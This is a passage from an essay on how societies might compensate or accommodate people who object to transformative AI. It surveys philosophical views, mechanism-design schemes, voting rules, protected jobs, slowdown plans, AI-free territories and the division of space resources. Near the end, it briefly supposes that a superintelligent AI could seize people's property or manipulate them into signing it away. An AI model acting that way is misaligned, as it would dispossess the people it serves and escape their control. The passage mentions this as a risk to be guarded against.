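The strongest objector in the ten-person example would need 25 to be as well off as before. Suppose 10 is for lost income and 15 is for her distress that her neighbours use AI. The compensation test counts both. If only the lost income deserves compensation, an equal payment of 10 covers it, and she has no claim to more.

Several thinkers have argued for leaving out wishes of this kind. The economist John Harsanyi thought that society should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but in 1977 he excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. That wouldn't exclude a monk's wish that his neighbours give up AI for the good of their souls. Harsanyi later favoured leaving out even kindly preferences about other people's lives.

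Dworkin excludes preferences about how other people live because counting them gives some people's interests too little weight. Suppose a programmer gains 5 from using AI at home, and ten neighbours, who are not otherwise affected, each dislike it by 1. If we count everything, her use of AI causes a net loss of 5, because her neighbours' opinions about how she should live outweigh her own interest. If we count only what people want for their own lives, the result is a gain of 5.

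In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of preference, and an objector may have all of them. A personal preference concerns her own life, such as keeping her job. A political preference concerns what other people should have, such as less access to AI. An impersonal preference concerns something else, such as the survival of human poetry. Impersonal preferences are often admirable, and governments act on them when they protect forests that most voters will never visit. But nobody expects the government to pay everyone who is sad when a tree is felled. An objector who cares about human poetry can ask for money to support poets, which is different from asking for money for herself.

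Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that respecting private choices can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it applies equally to a single subscription to an AI assistant. A monk would prefer that nobody use it, but he would rather use it himself than have it corrupt a young programmer, who thinks the monk would benefit greatly from it.

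| | Most preferred | Next | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | Nobody uses it | The monk uses it | The programmer uses it |
| Programmer | The monk uses it | The programmer uses it | Nobody uses it |

If each of them decides about their own use, the programmer will use the assistant and the monk won't. Yet both would prefer that he used it and she didn't. Giving them what they both prefer would mean overriding his choice about his own life. They could sign a contract requiring him to use it and her not to, but somebody would have to check what they did in private, and Sen doubted that a free society should enforce such contracts. Sen concluded that even a unanimous preference shouldn't always be followed when it depends on people's wishes about one another's private lives.

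Sen wasn't discussing compensation, but if the monk's wish about the programmer should not determine what she does, it is hard to see why he should be paid for it. Cohen similarly thinks that "offensive tastes", meaning the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others or in giving them less liberty, should count for nothing when we work out what is fair. Most objectors want to protect their neighbours, not dominate them, so it would often be unjust to call their wishes offensive. But paying people for other people's freedom would still be odd, because the bill would rise whenever someone became more intolerant.

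These arguments apply only when the use of AI is private. A translator whose clients switch to AI has lost income, and a person who might die because a company built something dangerous has a complaint about her own life, so neither is meddling. Other cases are less clear. If a choir closes because its members now spend their evenings with AI companions, the last singer has lost something she loved. But she never had a right to the others' company, and people don't normally owe one another compensation for taking up a different hobby.

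A secular philosopher who thinks it wrong to make a mind work for us believes that AI has victims, so her objection is not a wish about her neighbours' private lives. Bostrom and colleagues take the possibility of such victims seriously enough to make preventing the mistreatment of digital minds a separate condition for good policy. If she is right, any compensation should go to the machines, and paying her would not help them.

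### What each view would compensate

Nearly all of these views support compensating people for a risk to their lives, and none clearly supports compensating them for what others do in private. The views differ most on whether to compensate people who think AI is morally wrong. Most of the philosophers in the table never discussed AI, so the entries apply their principles to cases they didn't consider.

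| | Risk of catastrophe | Lost work | Dislike of using AI | Belief that AI is wrong | Wish that others not use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | Yes, a share for everyone | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Nozick | Yes, and perhaps for fear | No, if the cause is fair competition | No | No | No |
| Hansson | Yes, until the system benefits her fairly | Possibly | No | No | No |
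| Dworkin | Yes, as bad luck | Partly, as insurance would | Only if she wishes she didn't feel it | No | No |
| Cohen | Yes, as bad luck | Yes, if she couldn't avoid it | Yes, if she can't help it | Yes, in his later view | Not if it would restrict their liberty |
| Peter Jones | Not his subject | Not his subject | No | Only small adjustments | No |
| Van Parijs | Basic income only | Basic income only | Basic income only | Basic income only | Basic income only |

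## How could anyone find out who objects, and how strongly?

Anyone who wants to pay objectors more than other people has to find out who objects, and must rely mostly on what people say. If payments depend on the losses people report, supporters can gain by posing as objectors, and real objectors can gain by exaggerating.

### Claims that nobody can check

In the ten-person example, seven supporters each gain 5 from the technology, three objectors lose 4, 12 and 25, and there is 100 to share. If objectors receive exactly the loss they report and supporters divide the rest equally, a supporter who tells the truth is 13.43 better off. If she instead claims to lose 25, she gets 25 on top of the 5 she gains from the technology, so she is 30 better off. The mildest objector could make the same claim and gain 21 instead of breaking even.

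Dividing the gains so that everyone benefits equally would tempt people just as much to exaggerate their losses. In a group of ten, someone who claims an extra dollar of loss is paid that dollar, but everyone's benefit, including hers, falls by ten cents, so she comes out 90 cents ahead. Among 340 million people, she would keep almost the whole dollar.

A single false claim only moves money around. But if four of the seven supporters claim to lose 25, the total benefit appears to fall from 94 to −26, and the group abandons a project that was worth building.

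### The Groves mechanism

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to make honesty pay, building on earlier work by William Vickrey. With equal payments of 10, building is worth 15 to each supporter and 6, −2 and −15 to the objectors, or 94 in total. The simplest version then has three steps:

1. Each person i reports a number, xᵢ, for what building is worth to them.
2. The group builds if the reports add up to more than zero.
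3. If the group builds, each person also receives the sum of everyone else's reports.

If building is really worth vᵢ to person i, her benefit when the group builds is

vᵢ + (the sum of xⱼ over everyone else).

Her own report isn't in this formula and affects only whether the group builds. She wants the group to build exactly when the formula comes to more than zero. If she reports vᵢ, the group will build in exactly those cases, so she can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

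The extra payments are expensive. In the example, they total 846 for a project worth 94. The organisers can recover some of this money by charging each person an amount that depends only on other people's reports, so nobody can change their own charge by lying. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) call all such schemes the Groves family.

Clarke's version is the best known. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) explains that a person pays only if her report changes the decision, and that she then pays the amount everyone else loses from the change. In the ten-person example, no single report changes the decision, so nobody pays anything, nobody receives more than the original 10, and the strongest objector is still 15 worse off despite reporting truthfully.

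If she stood to lose 200 instead of 25, her report would stop the project, and she would have to pay 109 for stopping it. Osborne and Rubinstein note that people may find it unacceptable to pay when nothing has been built. An objector would have more reason than most to complain, since she would be paying to keep the world as it was.

The 109 she pays can't go to the other nine people either. If they shared it, a supporter could report 65 instead of 15, raise the penalty by 50, and collect about 5.6 more. Osborne and Rubinstein cite a general result that no scheme can always make honest reporting everyone's best choice, always pick the option with the larger total benefit, and have payments that add up to zero in every case. Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* proposes a version for large populations that comes close to balancing and charges nobody if nothing is built.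 But it relies on a government's power to tax rather than on everyone's agreement.

Wealth can also distort the result. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two rich people would each pay 100 for a project that slightly benefits them, while 99 poor people whom it would badly hurt could each pay only 1 to stop it. The project goes ahead and the rich pay nothing. The same could easily happen with investors and truck drivers.

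### Why unanimous consent fails in large groups

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision about a project that needs everyone's agreement, so nobody can be made to accept a loss. Each person alone knows what the project is worth to them, and all the money has to come from the project. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

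In the ten-person example, suppose the group knows that nobody loses more than 25 but doesn't know each person's loss. Since no single report can change the decision, anyone can safely claim to lose 25. To be sure of leaving nobody worse off without rewarding lies, the group has to pay everyone 25. That would cost 250, but it has only 100. If it knew each person's loss, it could compensate everyone for 41.

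In a small group, people might hold back from lying about their objections for fear of sinking a project they want. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that this fear fades as the group grows, because each person has less influence. If 340 million people voted by tossing coins, the chance that any one vote would decide the result is about 1 in 23,000. Somebody who stood to gain $100,000 from the project would therefore risk about $4, on average, by lying. A different voting rule wouldn't help much, since Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, showed that majority rule gives as many people real influence as any rule can.

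Compensating one American in ten for a loss of $10,000 a year, as in the earlier example, would cost $340 billion a year. If officials couldn't tell who those people were and had to pay everyone, it would cost $3.4 trillion a year.

Mailath and Postlewaite assume that one person's gain or loss reveals nothing about anyone else's. This is doubtful for AI, because a frightening accident could turn millions of people against it at once. Lehrer and Neeman allow neighbours to have similar views, as long as anything affecting the whole population is already known and the rules treat everyone alike. They still find that a large group either stays almost as it was or forces a loss on somebody. Other economists have shown that when people's views are linked, an organiser can use carefully designed bets to get them to reveal their true views. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this would work in a large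 group, because the organiser would need to know what each person believes about particular other people.

Oil fields are a real example. A field usually yields more if its owners run it as one unit, but they have to agree on how to share the proceeds. Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that in 1975, more than a century after Americans first struck oil, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified, although nearly everyone agreed that unifying them would be more efficient.

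A seller who can turn people away has a much easier task. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) shows that a large group can often pay for something by charging a fixed fee and excluding anyone who doesn't pay. A chatbot company can do this, but nobody can exclude a truck driver from AI's effects on his job, or a mother from the risk of a catastrophe.

Supporters might not come to the negotiations. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2002) describes communities that would all benefit from less pollution. Each does better by staying away and letting the others pay for the clean-up, so no agreement lasts. By the paper's formulas, ten similar communities would reduce pollution by only a hundredth of the ideal amount. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a government has to impose a solution. Supporters asked to contribute to a fund for objectors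 would have the same reason to stay away and let others pay.

Unanimous consent in return for compensation is therefore a poor test of whether transformative AI is worth having. A large society would probably fail to reach it even if the gains could cover every loss several times over. A government that goes ahead anyway will have to leave some people worse off or overpay many others, and whether it may do so without their consent is a moral question.

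### Auctions for unwanted sites

When the harm stays in one place, communities can bid to accept it. Michael O'Hare suggested in 1977 that an auction might stop towns from exaggerating the compensation they would need to host a facility such as a waste site. Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985), in *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, worked out a version in which each community names its price. The lowest bidder hosts the site and receives its bid. Each losing community pays its own bid divided by the number of losing communities, so a town that names a high price pays more if the site goes elsewhere.

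The table shows their example with three communities, each bidding cautiously so that it does equally well whether or not it hosts the site.

| Community | Needs to host the site | Would pay to have it elsewhere | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Pays 4 and breaks even |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Hosts, receives 6 and gains 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 10 | Pays 5 and gains 2 |

Nobody is worse off, and there are 3 left over. Clarke's scheme would have left all three communities worse off than if there were no site. The auction limits exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Community 2 needs 5 but asks for 6, and it could ask for 7.99 if it knew the other bids.

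Poor communities may end up with most of the unwanted sites because they will accept less money. To prevent this, Kunreuther and colleagues suggest adding a lottery. Every community bids, a random draw picks one as the provisional host, and the others may then raise their bids to avoid being chosen. They still pay according to their first bids, so a poor town can bid low at first, owe little, and have a good chance of avoiding the site.

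An auction like this could help place a data centre if the neighbouring towns wanted one somewhere in the region. It can't settle objections to AI itself, because an objector is no better off when another town hosts the machines. Even with ordinary facilities, the harm may spread beyond the host town. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* finds that efficient, voluntary and balanced schemes can still exist in that case, but the payments needed to get communities to report honestly often conflict with common views about who deserves compensation.

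### Offers that only a sincere objector would take

A government could offer something that only an objector would want, instead of asking people how much they mind AI. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied this approach for welfare payments in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. They recommend conditions that burden impostors much more than the intended recipients. If a benefit is worth 100 to one person and 10 to another, a tedious application that is a burden of 11 to each will deter only the second. It is better to provide part of the benefit as goods that the intended recipients would have bought anyway and impostors don't want.

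Applied to AI, the condition might be that anyone who takes a larger payment has to give up AI services. Suppose that the 5 each supporter gains in the ten-person example comes entirely from using AI, and that the objectors wouldn't use it anyway. A supporter will give it up for anything over 5, so the extra payment can't be more than that. If everyone gets 8.5 and people who renounce AI get just under 5 more, this uses all the money. The objector who loses 12 is fully compensated, but the one who loses 25 is still about 11.5 short.

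This method would work better as AI became more useful. If using AI were worth 20 to each supporter, the extra payment could be almost 20, and the strongest objector would be only about 1 short. AI-free land could serve the same purpose, because few programmers would want to live on it. The Amish exemption from Social Security worked partly this way, since members had to give up their pensions to escape the tax.

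Kunreuther and colleagues describe a case that seems to be an accidental version of this. Environmentalists sued to stop a coal-fired power plant in Wyoming and turned down $15 million because it looked like a bribe. They later settled for a $7.5 million trust fund that could be spent only on preserving 60 miles of river habitat for whooping cranes and other birds. Someone who only wanted money would have preferred the first offer.

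But a person who can do without AI may give it up even if she doesn't object to its existence. The farmer who doesn't object to AI would collect the larger payment although she has lost nothing, while the translator who would abolish AI but needs it for her work would get only the smaller one. Officials would also have to check whether people kept their promise to give up AI, which could mean searching their phones for chatbots.

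### Paying by group

A government could pay people according to facts it can check, such as their job, their address or the books they have written, instead of asking how they feel. Anthropic's settlement with authors worked roughly like this, since nobody had to measure how much each writer minded.

This approach wastes some money. Suppose a country has a million truck drivers, and AI costs 600,000 of them $10,000 a year each and the rest nothing. Paying all of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion, of which $4 billion would go to people who had lost nothing. That may still be cheaper than accepting claims from anyone who says AI has hurt them. The government should probably pay only people who were driving before it announced the payment, or others will take up driving to collect it.

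The objectors who are hardest to compensate don't belong to any group that officials could use to identify them. Officials can look up who drove a truck last year, but not who is very worried about extinction. They could pay members of certain religious orders, but many members may not mind AI, and a secular philosopher who shares a monk's objection would receive nothing.

### Voting on what is acceptable

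In a yes-or-no majority vote, nobody gains by voting against the option they prefer, so the vote can show whether people accept AI. But as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it ignores how much each person cares. If everyone received a payment of 10, eight of the ten people would vote to build, whether the strongest objector lost 25 or 200. If the loss were 200, building would do more harm than good.

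A higher threshold protects more people. If building needed nine votes out of ten, the two people who lose from it could stop it. But they could stop it even when the other eight would gain far more than the two would lose. Any threshold below 100% also leaves somebody without a veto.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues look for rules that turn individual consent into society's consent. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The rules then produce a list, possibly empty, of the options that society could reasonably allow, and the choice from that list is made later. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving an option off: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

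To protect minorities, they let a group of voters block an option that every member finds unacceptable and ranks low enough. Let s be the group's share of all voters, and b the share of options that everyone in the group prefers to the one in question. The group can block that option if

b > 1 − s.

A group with just over a quarter of the votes can block an option if all its members rank it last of four. Dong and colleagues prefer a variant that divides the group's size by the number of voters who accept the option, instead of the total number of voters. This makes unpopular options easier to block, and no option can pass unless at least half of the voters accept it.

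These rules were tested on 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question. In 50 cases, simple majority approval let through at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block. The basic blocking rule protected minorities, but in 52 cases it let through an answer that fewer than half of the people accepted. The variant let through neither kind of answer in any of the cases.

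If the only options are to build transformative AI or not, b is one half. Blocking it then takes more than half of the voters under the basic rule, or more than a third under the variant if everyone else accepts it. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans preferred a pause. If they all considered further development unacceptable, they could block it under the variant but not under the basic rule.

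The result depends heavily on the number of options. If the only options are "build" and "don't build", a quarter of the voters can't block either one when everyone else accepts building. Suppose an official replaces "build" with nine slightly different plans for building, making ten options in all. Under the basic rule, that quarter could block the two plans it liked least, but not the other seven. It would appear to have gained power, but AI would still be built.

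Dong and colleagues also assume that people vote honestly, and leave the question of when they would to later research. Someone who would tolerate AI but prefers a world without it could help block it by calling it unacceptable. The voting rules involve no payments, so they can't show whether compensation would change anyone's mind. They also use only the order in which voters rank the options, so a person who expects AI to kill her children has no more power to block it than a person who finds chatbots annoying.

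## What could objectors be offered instead of money?

A government can offer people a human tax official without finding out how much each of them minds AI. The ones who care will ask for the official, and most of the others will choose whatever is quicker. Non-cash offers may also avoid some of the offence that a cheque can cause. But each offer suits only certain objectors, and somebody else has to bear the cost.

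### A person to deal with

Several existing and proposed laws let people avoid automated systems, although legislators were mostly thinking of frustrated customers. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person. In the US, a 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and transfer them to a human on request. The Swiss canton of Geneva went further in 2023, when 94% of voters supported adding a right to "digital integrity" to its constitution, including a right to live offline.

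Other laws cover automated decisions. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have serious effects, and it usually entitles the person affected to have a human step in. California has adopted rules that will require companies, from January 2027, to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company can instead let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

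These rights would suit the carpenter, who mostly wants to keep AI out of his own life. They would do less for a monk who thinks AI should have no part in his affairs, because a human official may still consult a computer's recommendation before deciding.

The cost to other people is modest if enough objectors use the service. Suppose a million people phone a company each year, a call costs $8 with a person and $0.50 with AI, and one caller in ten asks for a person. The extra cost is $750,000, or 75 cents per caller. If only one in a thousand asked, the company would still need to keep trained staff on hand, and each call could become very expensive. The company might then let waiting times grow until people stopped asking.

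### Protected work and protected places

Governments can also reserve some work for people. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for paperwork. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in large self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Unions can bargain for similar protection. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, film and television companies can't require a writer to use AI. The translator whose clients expect her to use AI would like such a clause, but she is a freelancer with no union to negotiate one.

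Protecting a job can cost far more than the job pays. If a driverless truck could move a load for $1,200 instead of $2,000, and a driver moves 150 loads a year, keeping him employed costs customers $120,000 a year, twice his $60,000 wage. It would be cheaper to pay him to stay at home, but then he would lose the standing that comes from being useful. He might lose some of that standing even if he kept the job, if everyone knew he had it only because the law kept out driverless trucks.

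It is hard to keep a place free of a technology that the neighbours want. Since 1958 the US has restricted radio transmitters across 13,000 square miles around an observatory at Green Bank, West Virginia. People who believe that wireless signals make them ill have moved there for the quiet, but many houses in the area now have Wi-Fi. An AI-free village would face the same difficulty as soon as one household bought an AI assistant, unless all the residents had agreed to a ban and somebody enforced it.

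### A slower pace

A slower transition would help many workers without anyone having to decide which jobs to protect. Suppose driverless trucks replace drivers at a steady rate and in random order. A driver who is 15 years from retirement can expect to lose 12.5 years of work if the change takes five years, 5.6 if it takes 20, and 2.8 if it takes 40. But a slower transition would harm people who would have benefited sooner, including patients waiting for a cure.

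The most detailed plan for slowing down AI is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It is a story about what the group thinks governments should do, called Plan A, in which the US and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

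Many objectors would find the pace of change alarming even under this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A yearly "citizen's dividend" would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter told the AI Futures Project that most people don't want to live in such a world and that $1 million a year wouldn't make up for it. He would stop work on general AI as soon as possible, keep a few narrow uses such as drug development, and let 2026's AI systems spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years.

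The plan offers more to people who fear a catastrophe, since the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. In the earlier calculation with g equal to 2, no amount of money is enough once the risk reaches 14.3%, though an objector might accept a 15% risk if AI also lengthened her life. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5% to 20%.

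A slowdown can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Cheaper chips would also make it easier to build dangerous AI in secret. If a pause broke down, developers could start racing again with far more computing power, so Kokotajlo wants the agreement to require the destruction of data centres built since it began. An objector who wants a permanent halt would be relying on every future government to uphold the agreement.

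### Votes, and shares that people refuse

A government could also give objectors some of the control that Trammell and Ho discuss, without the income. In Germany, workers elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the shareholders' side has the deciding vote in a tie. Objectors with a few seats at an AI company would learn of its plans early and could argue against them, but they would lose any vote that mattered to the owners. Some objectors, such as a monk who thinks the whole business is wrong, may not want to help run it.

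If he also refuses his dividend, returning it to the fund would raise everyone else's payment slightly, so his refusal would benefit the people who accepted. The government could instead keep the money in trust until he changed his mind or his heirs claimed it. With the Sanders bill's $1,030 a year and a 5% return, the trust would hold about $68,000 after 30 years.

That return might come from AI shares, which the monk objects to. An investment he could accept, returning 2%, would leave about $42,000. He might not mind the difference, but an heir who doesn't share his beliefs could reasonably complain about losing $26,000 because of them. The monk has no children, so the law would have to specify whether a nephew or the monk's order could claim the money.

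Holding an objector's share in a trust could still help an AI company, which could point to the trust as proof that it had paid. The Sioux have never taken the money held in trust for the Black Hills, but the government still has the land. The law could state that an unclaimed share doesn't count as consent, and let the objector direct it to a purpose such as buying farmland where nobody uses AI. The experiments with symbolic concessions suggest that an apology, or a promise never to train on a novelist's books again, might mean more to some objectors than a trust or a say in how their share is spent.

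### Separate territories

An objector who is offered a protected job or human officials still lives in a society that runs on AI. The framework Nozick proposes in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* could let her leave it. He argues that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them, so they should be able to found whatever communities they like. A community may be as strict as its members wish, but it can't force anyone to join or stop anyone from leaving. Nozick wasn't writing about AI, but his framework would easily allow a community without it.

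The amount of land needed would depend on how densely the objectors wanted to live. If one American in ten moved to a territory as thinly populated as Iowa, they would need about 600,000 square miles, or a sixth of the country's land. At the density of New Jersey, they would need only 27,000 square miles, a little more than the area of West Virginia. Either way, people already live on most of the suitable land, and some of them would have to sell their property and leave, or give up AI.

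Plan A would instead put the AI economy in the reservation. Astral Codex Ten describes special economic zones, monitored by all the countries involved, with restrictions on AI-assisted growth elsewhere. This would keep giant factories away from people's homes, and nobody outside the zones would have to move. But people everywhere would still use the AI and the goods it made, so the zones would do more to protect the landscape than to preserve a way of life.

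Children pose a problem for Nozick because they don't choose where they grow up. He thinks they should somehow learn what other communities are like, and admits that some parents would want to prevent this. American courts have tended to side with the parents. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish families take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted.

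Around 85% of Amish children now join the church as adults. That could mean they like the life, or that someone with eight years of school and no money finds it hard to leave. Leaving an AI-free territory would be even harder if the economy outside had doubled every year since the person was born. The trust could use the dividends that parents refused to pay for a young person's education and first home outside. Parents might see this as a bribe to abandon them, but without the money some young people couldn't afford to use their right to leave.

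The territory would be hard to defend because it would quickly become weak relative to its neighbours. If its economy grew by 2% a year and a neighbour's doubled every year, the ratio of the neighbour's economy to its own would increase about 840-fold in ten years. The objectors would survive only if the neighbour chose to leave them alone. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, shows that this can happen. Its people violently reject visitors, and India forbids anyone to approach. Their isolation depends on the restraint of India, which has a navy, and an AI-free territory would similarly depend on AI that other people controlled.

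The borders of an AI-free territory would keep out chatbots and noisy data centres, but not a pandemic designed with AI. Inspectors might even have to search the territory, since it would be a good place to hide a laboratory.

Some objectors wouldn't be satisfied with a territory of their own, however large. Nozick distinguishes people who want their ideal community to exist somewhere, people who hope to persuade everyone else to join, and people who would force everyone to join. His framework suits a farmer who does without AI and a monk who preaches against it. It offers nothing to someone who wants AI stopped everywhere because she thinks it degrades human beings. But a mother who wants AI stopped everywhere because she fears for her children's safety has a reason to interfere with other communities that even a defender of Nozick's framework could accept.

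### When there is enough for everyone

Land on Earth is limited, so giving objectors a territory takes something from other people. The conflict might be milder if AI opened up vastly more resources. Alongside "universal benefit", Bostrom and colleagues set a condition of "magnanimity", under which a very rich society should grant wishes that require few resources if people have little objection to them apart from the resources used. The condition covers "resource-satiable" values, which can be satisfied with a limited amount of resources.

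The engineer Eric Drexler made a related argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If cooperation would make the total enormously larger, opposed groups can each get most of what they want, rather than gaining only at each other's expense as they would when dividing a fixed amount. This makes fighting over the shares a poor gamble.

Suppose two groups have 50 units of resources each. If they cooperate, AI will raise the total to 10,000 and each will get half. If one group fights for everything, it gets all 10,000 if it wins and keeps only its present 50 if it loses. Suppose also that each group values every doubling of its resources equally. Going from 50 to 5,000 is 6.6 doublings, and going from 50 to 10,000 is 7.6, so fighting makes sense only for a group with more than an 87% chance of winning. If AI would raise the total only to 400, a chance above 67% would be enough.

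The argument depends on what people want. In the table, the objectors start with 30 of the 100 units. After the growth, they get 100 of the 10,000 units, and everyone else uses the rest for AI.

| What an objector wants | Before: 30 of 100 units | After: 100 of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units for a life without AI | She has half of what she needs | She has everything she needs, and 40 to spare |
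| Most of the world free of AI | 30% is free of AI | 1% is free of AI |
| As little AI as possible | 70 units go to AI | 9,900 units go to AI |

The objector in the first row is now completely satisfied, and this took 1% of the others' resources. Growth has made things worse for the other two. Offering them more resources to live on wouldn't help, because they want other people to have less AI. Giving the objector in the last row everything she wants would take all 9,900 of the others' units, so her aim isn't resource-satiable and magnanimity doesn't cover it.

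An objector's reasons might leave room for a deal. A philosopher who opposes AI because she thinks it enslaves artificial minds could accept 9,900 units of AI if none of it could suffer or if its owners treated it well. Those conditions would not satisfy someone who thinks that only human beings should think.

### Dividing the galaxies

The AI Futures Project has also considered how to share resources in space, including by auctioning galaxies. Astral Codex Ten explains that the project put this material in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space because it feared the auctions would put policymakers off.

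In the epilogue, people receive claims to parts of the reachable universe, which they can sell or exchange for property on Earth. The supplement suggests making people wait before they sell. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Another idea is to reserve 10% for people who have behaved altruistically. Slavery and torture would be illegal everywhere.

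The reachable universe contains about as much matter as 20 billion galaxies like ours, so 10 billion people would get roughly two galaxies each. The value of two galaxies is very hard to estimate. If all the galaxies sold for as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion, each person's share would sell for $50,000. At a hundredth of that price, a share would sell for $500, and a later government might well cancel the sales as unfair.

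Critics of the plan expect trade to create permanent inequality. Rich people would buy up the claims, and how much money someone had when superintelligence arrived would determine their family's position forever. This could affect how long people live as well as what luxuries they have, because keeping people alive and thinking would take energy, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much energy as one. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the industry. Objectors who had stayed out of the AI economy would probably have little money when trading began, so they would be more likely to sell than to buy.

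The critics would therefore make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Americans already can't sell their Social Security benefits or their kidneys. The usual objection is that this blocks trades that both sides want. The critics reply that almost everyone would find some use for a galaxy, and that we already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery.

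Another proposal is to leave most of the universe unallocated and release it in rings, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. That would let later generations correct mistakes. But if each round gives every person a share, people could have many children or copy themselves to collect more. One answer is to count all of a person's copies as one person.

More basically, property rights might not survive at all. *Dos Capital* lists the conditions under which investors could end up owning galaxies, including that humans stay in control of their decisions and that others respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owns. Property rights depend on someone being able to enforce them. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it. A superintelligent AI could likewise take people's property, or persuade them to sign it away. But an AI that did what its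 makers intended might follow the law, as current systems are meant to, and AIs that traded with one another might have reason to keep a system of property that prevented fights. Like any promise of later payment, the claims would be worth least to objectors who expect AI to kill everyone.

Even a working system would need policing across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the supplement's suggestion that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few rules. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force and fraud. The result would resemble his framework on a cosmic scale, with each star system free to govern itself as long as it didn't seize other people's resources, endanger the universe or cause mass suffering.

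Forethought admits that this would mean extensive surveillance, that a shared flaw could put every settlement at risk, and that a bad set of rules might last forever. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the machines could enforce only those few rules. A community that rejected AI could have its own star under this system, but only with a superintelligent AI watching over it, which for the monk would defeat the purpose of leaving.

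### Leaving Earth as it is

Many objectors have no interest in the stars. Suppose the farmer wants Earth to stay roughly as it is, with its forests and villages, and with people doing most of the work. One planet is a negligible share of 20 billion galaxies, so she might expect others to grant her wish out of magnanimity. But billions of other people live on Earth, and many of them want AI doctors and robot builders here. They have a reason to object besides the resources her wish would take up, so it fails the condition.

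She could instead try to buy what she wants. If claims were tradable and hers sold for $50,000, she could afford about 11 acres of average American farmland at 2025 prices. The price would rise if her neighbours had $1.6 million a year to spend, because AI can't make more of the Earth's surface. Inalienable shares would be worse for her because she couldn't exchange two distant galaxies for even one field. But they would suit the objector who wants as little AI as possible, because she could leave her galaxies empty and nobody could tempt her or her descendants to sell.

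Releasing resources in stages would also affect the two objectors differently. If the stages were set by date, 70% of the universe would still be untouched after a thousand years, which would please the second objector but do nothing for Earth. If they were set by distance, development would begin near our sun.

A better model for the farmer might be a short story on the website for the book What We Owe the Future, in which humanity agrees to leave alone any galaxy with at least a 1% chance of naturally developing advanced life. This protects a third of the galaxies humanity could affect, before it divides the rest equally among 12 billion people. If governments treated parts of Earth the same way, she wouldn't have to outbid anybody for them. They could move the heaviest industry into space and protect large areas from development, as they already do with national parks. She would get the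 forests, but probably not a world where people did most of the work.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues for delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Temporary protection for Earth would worry the farmer, because a later government could let it lapse. But other people would find it easier to accept than permanent protection, because they could still build on the land in a century. Clearing a forest for a robot factory is harder to reverse, since the forest may never grow back the same.
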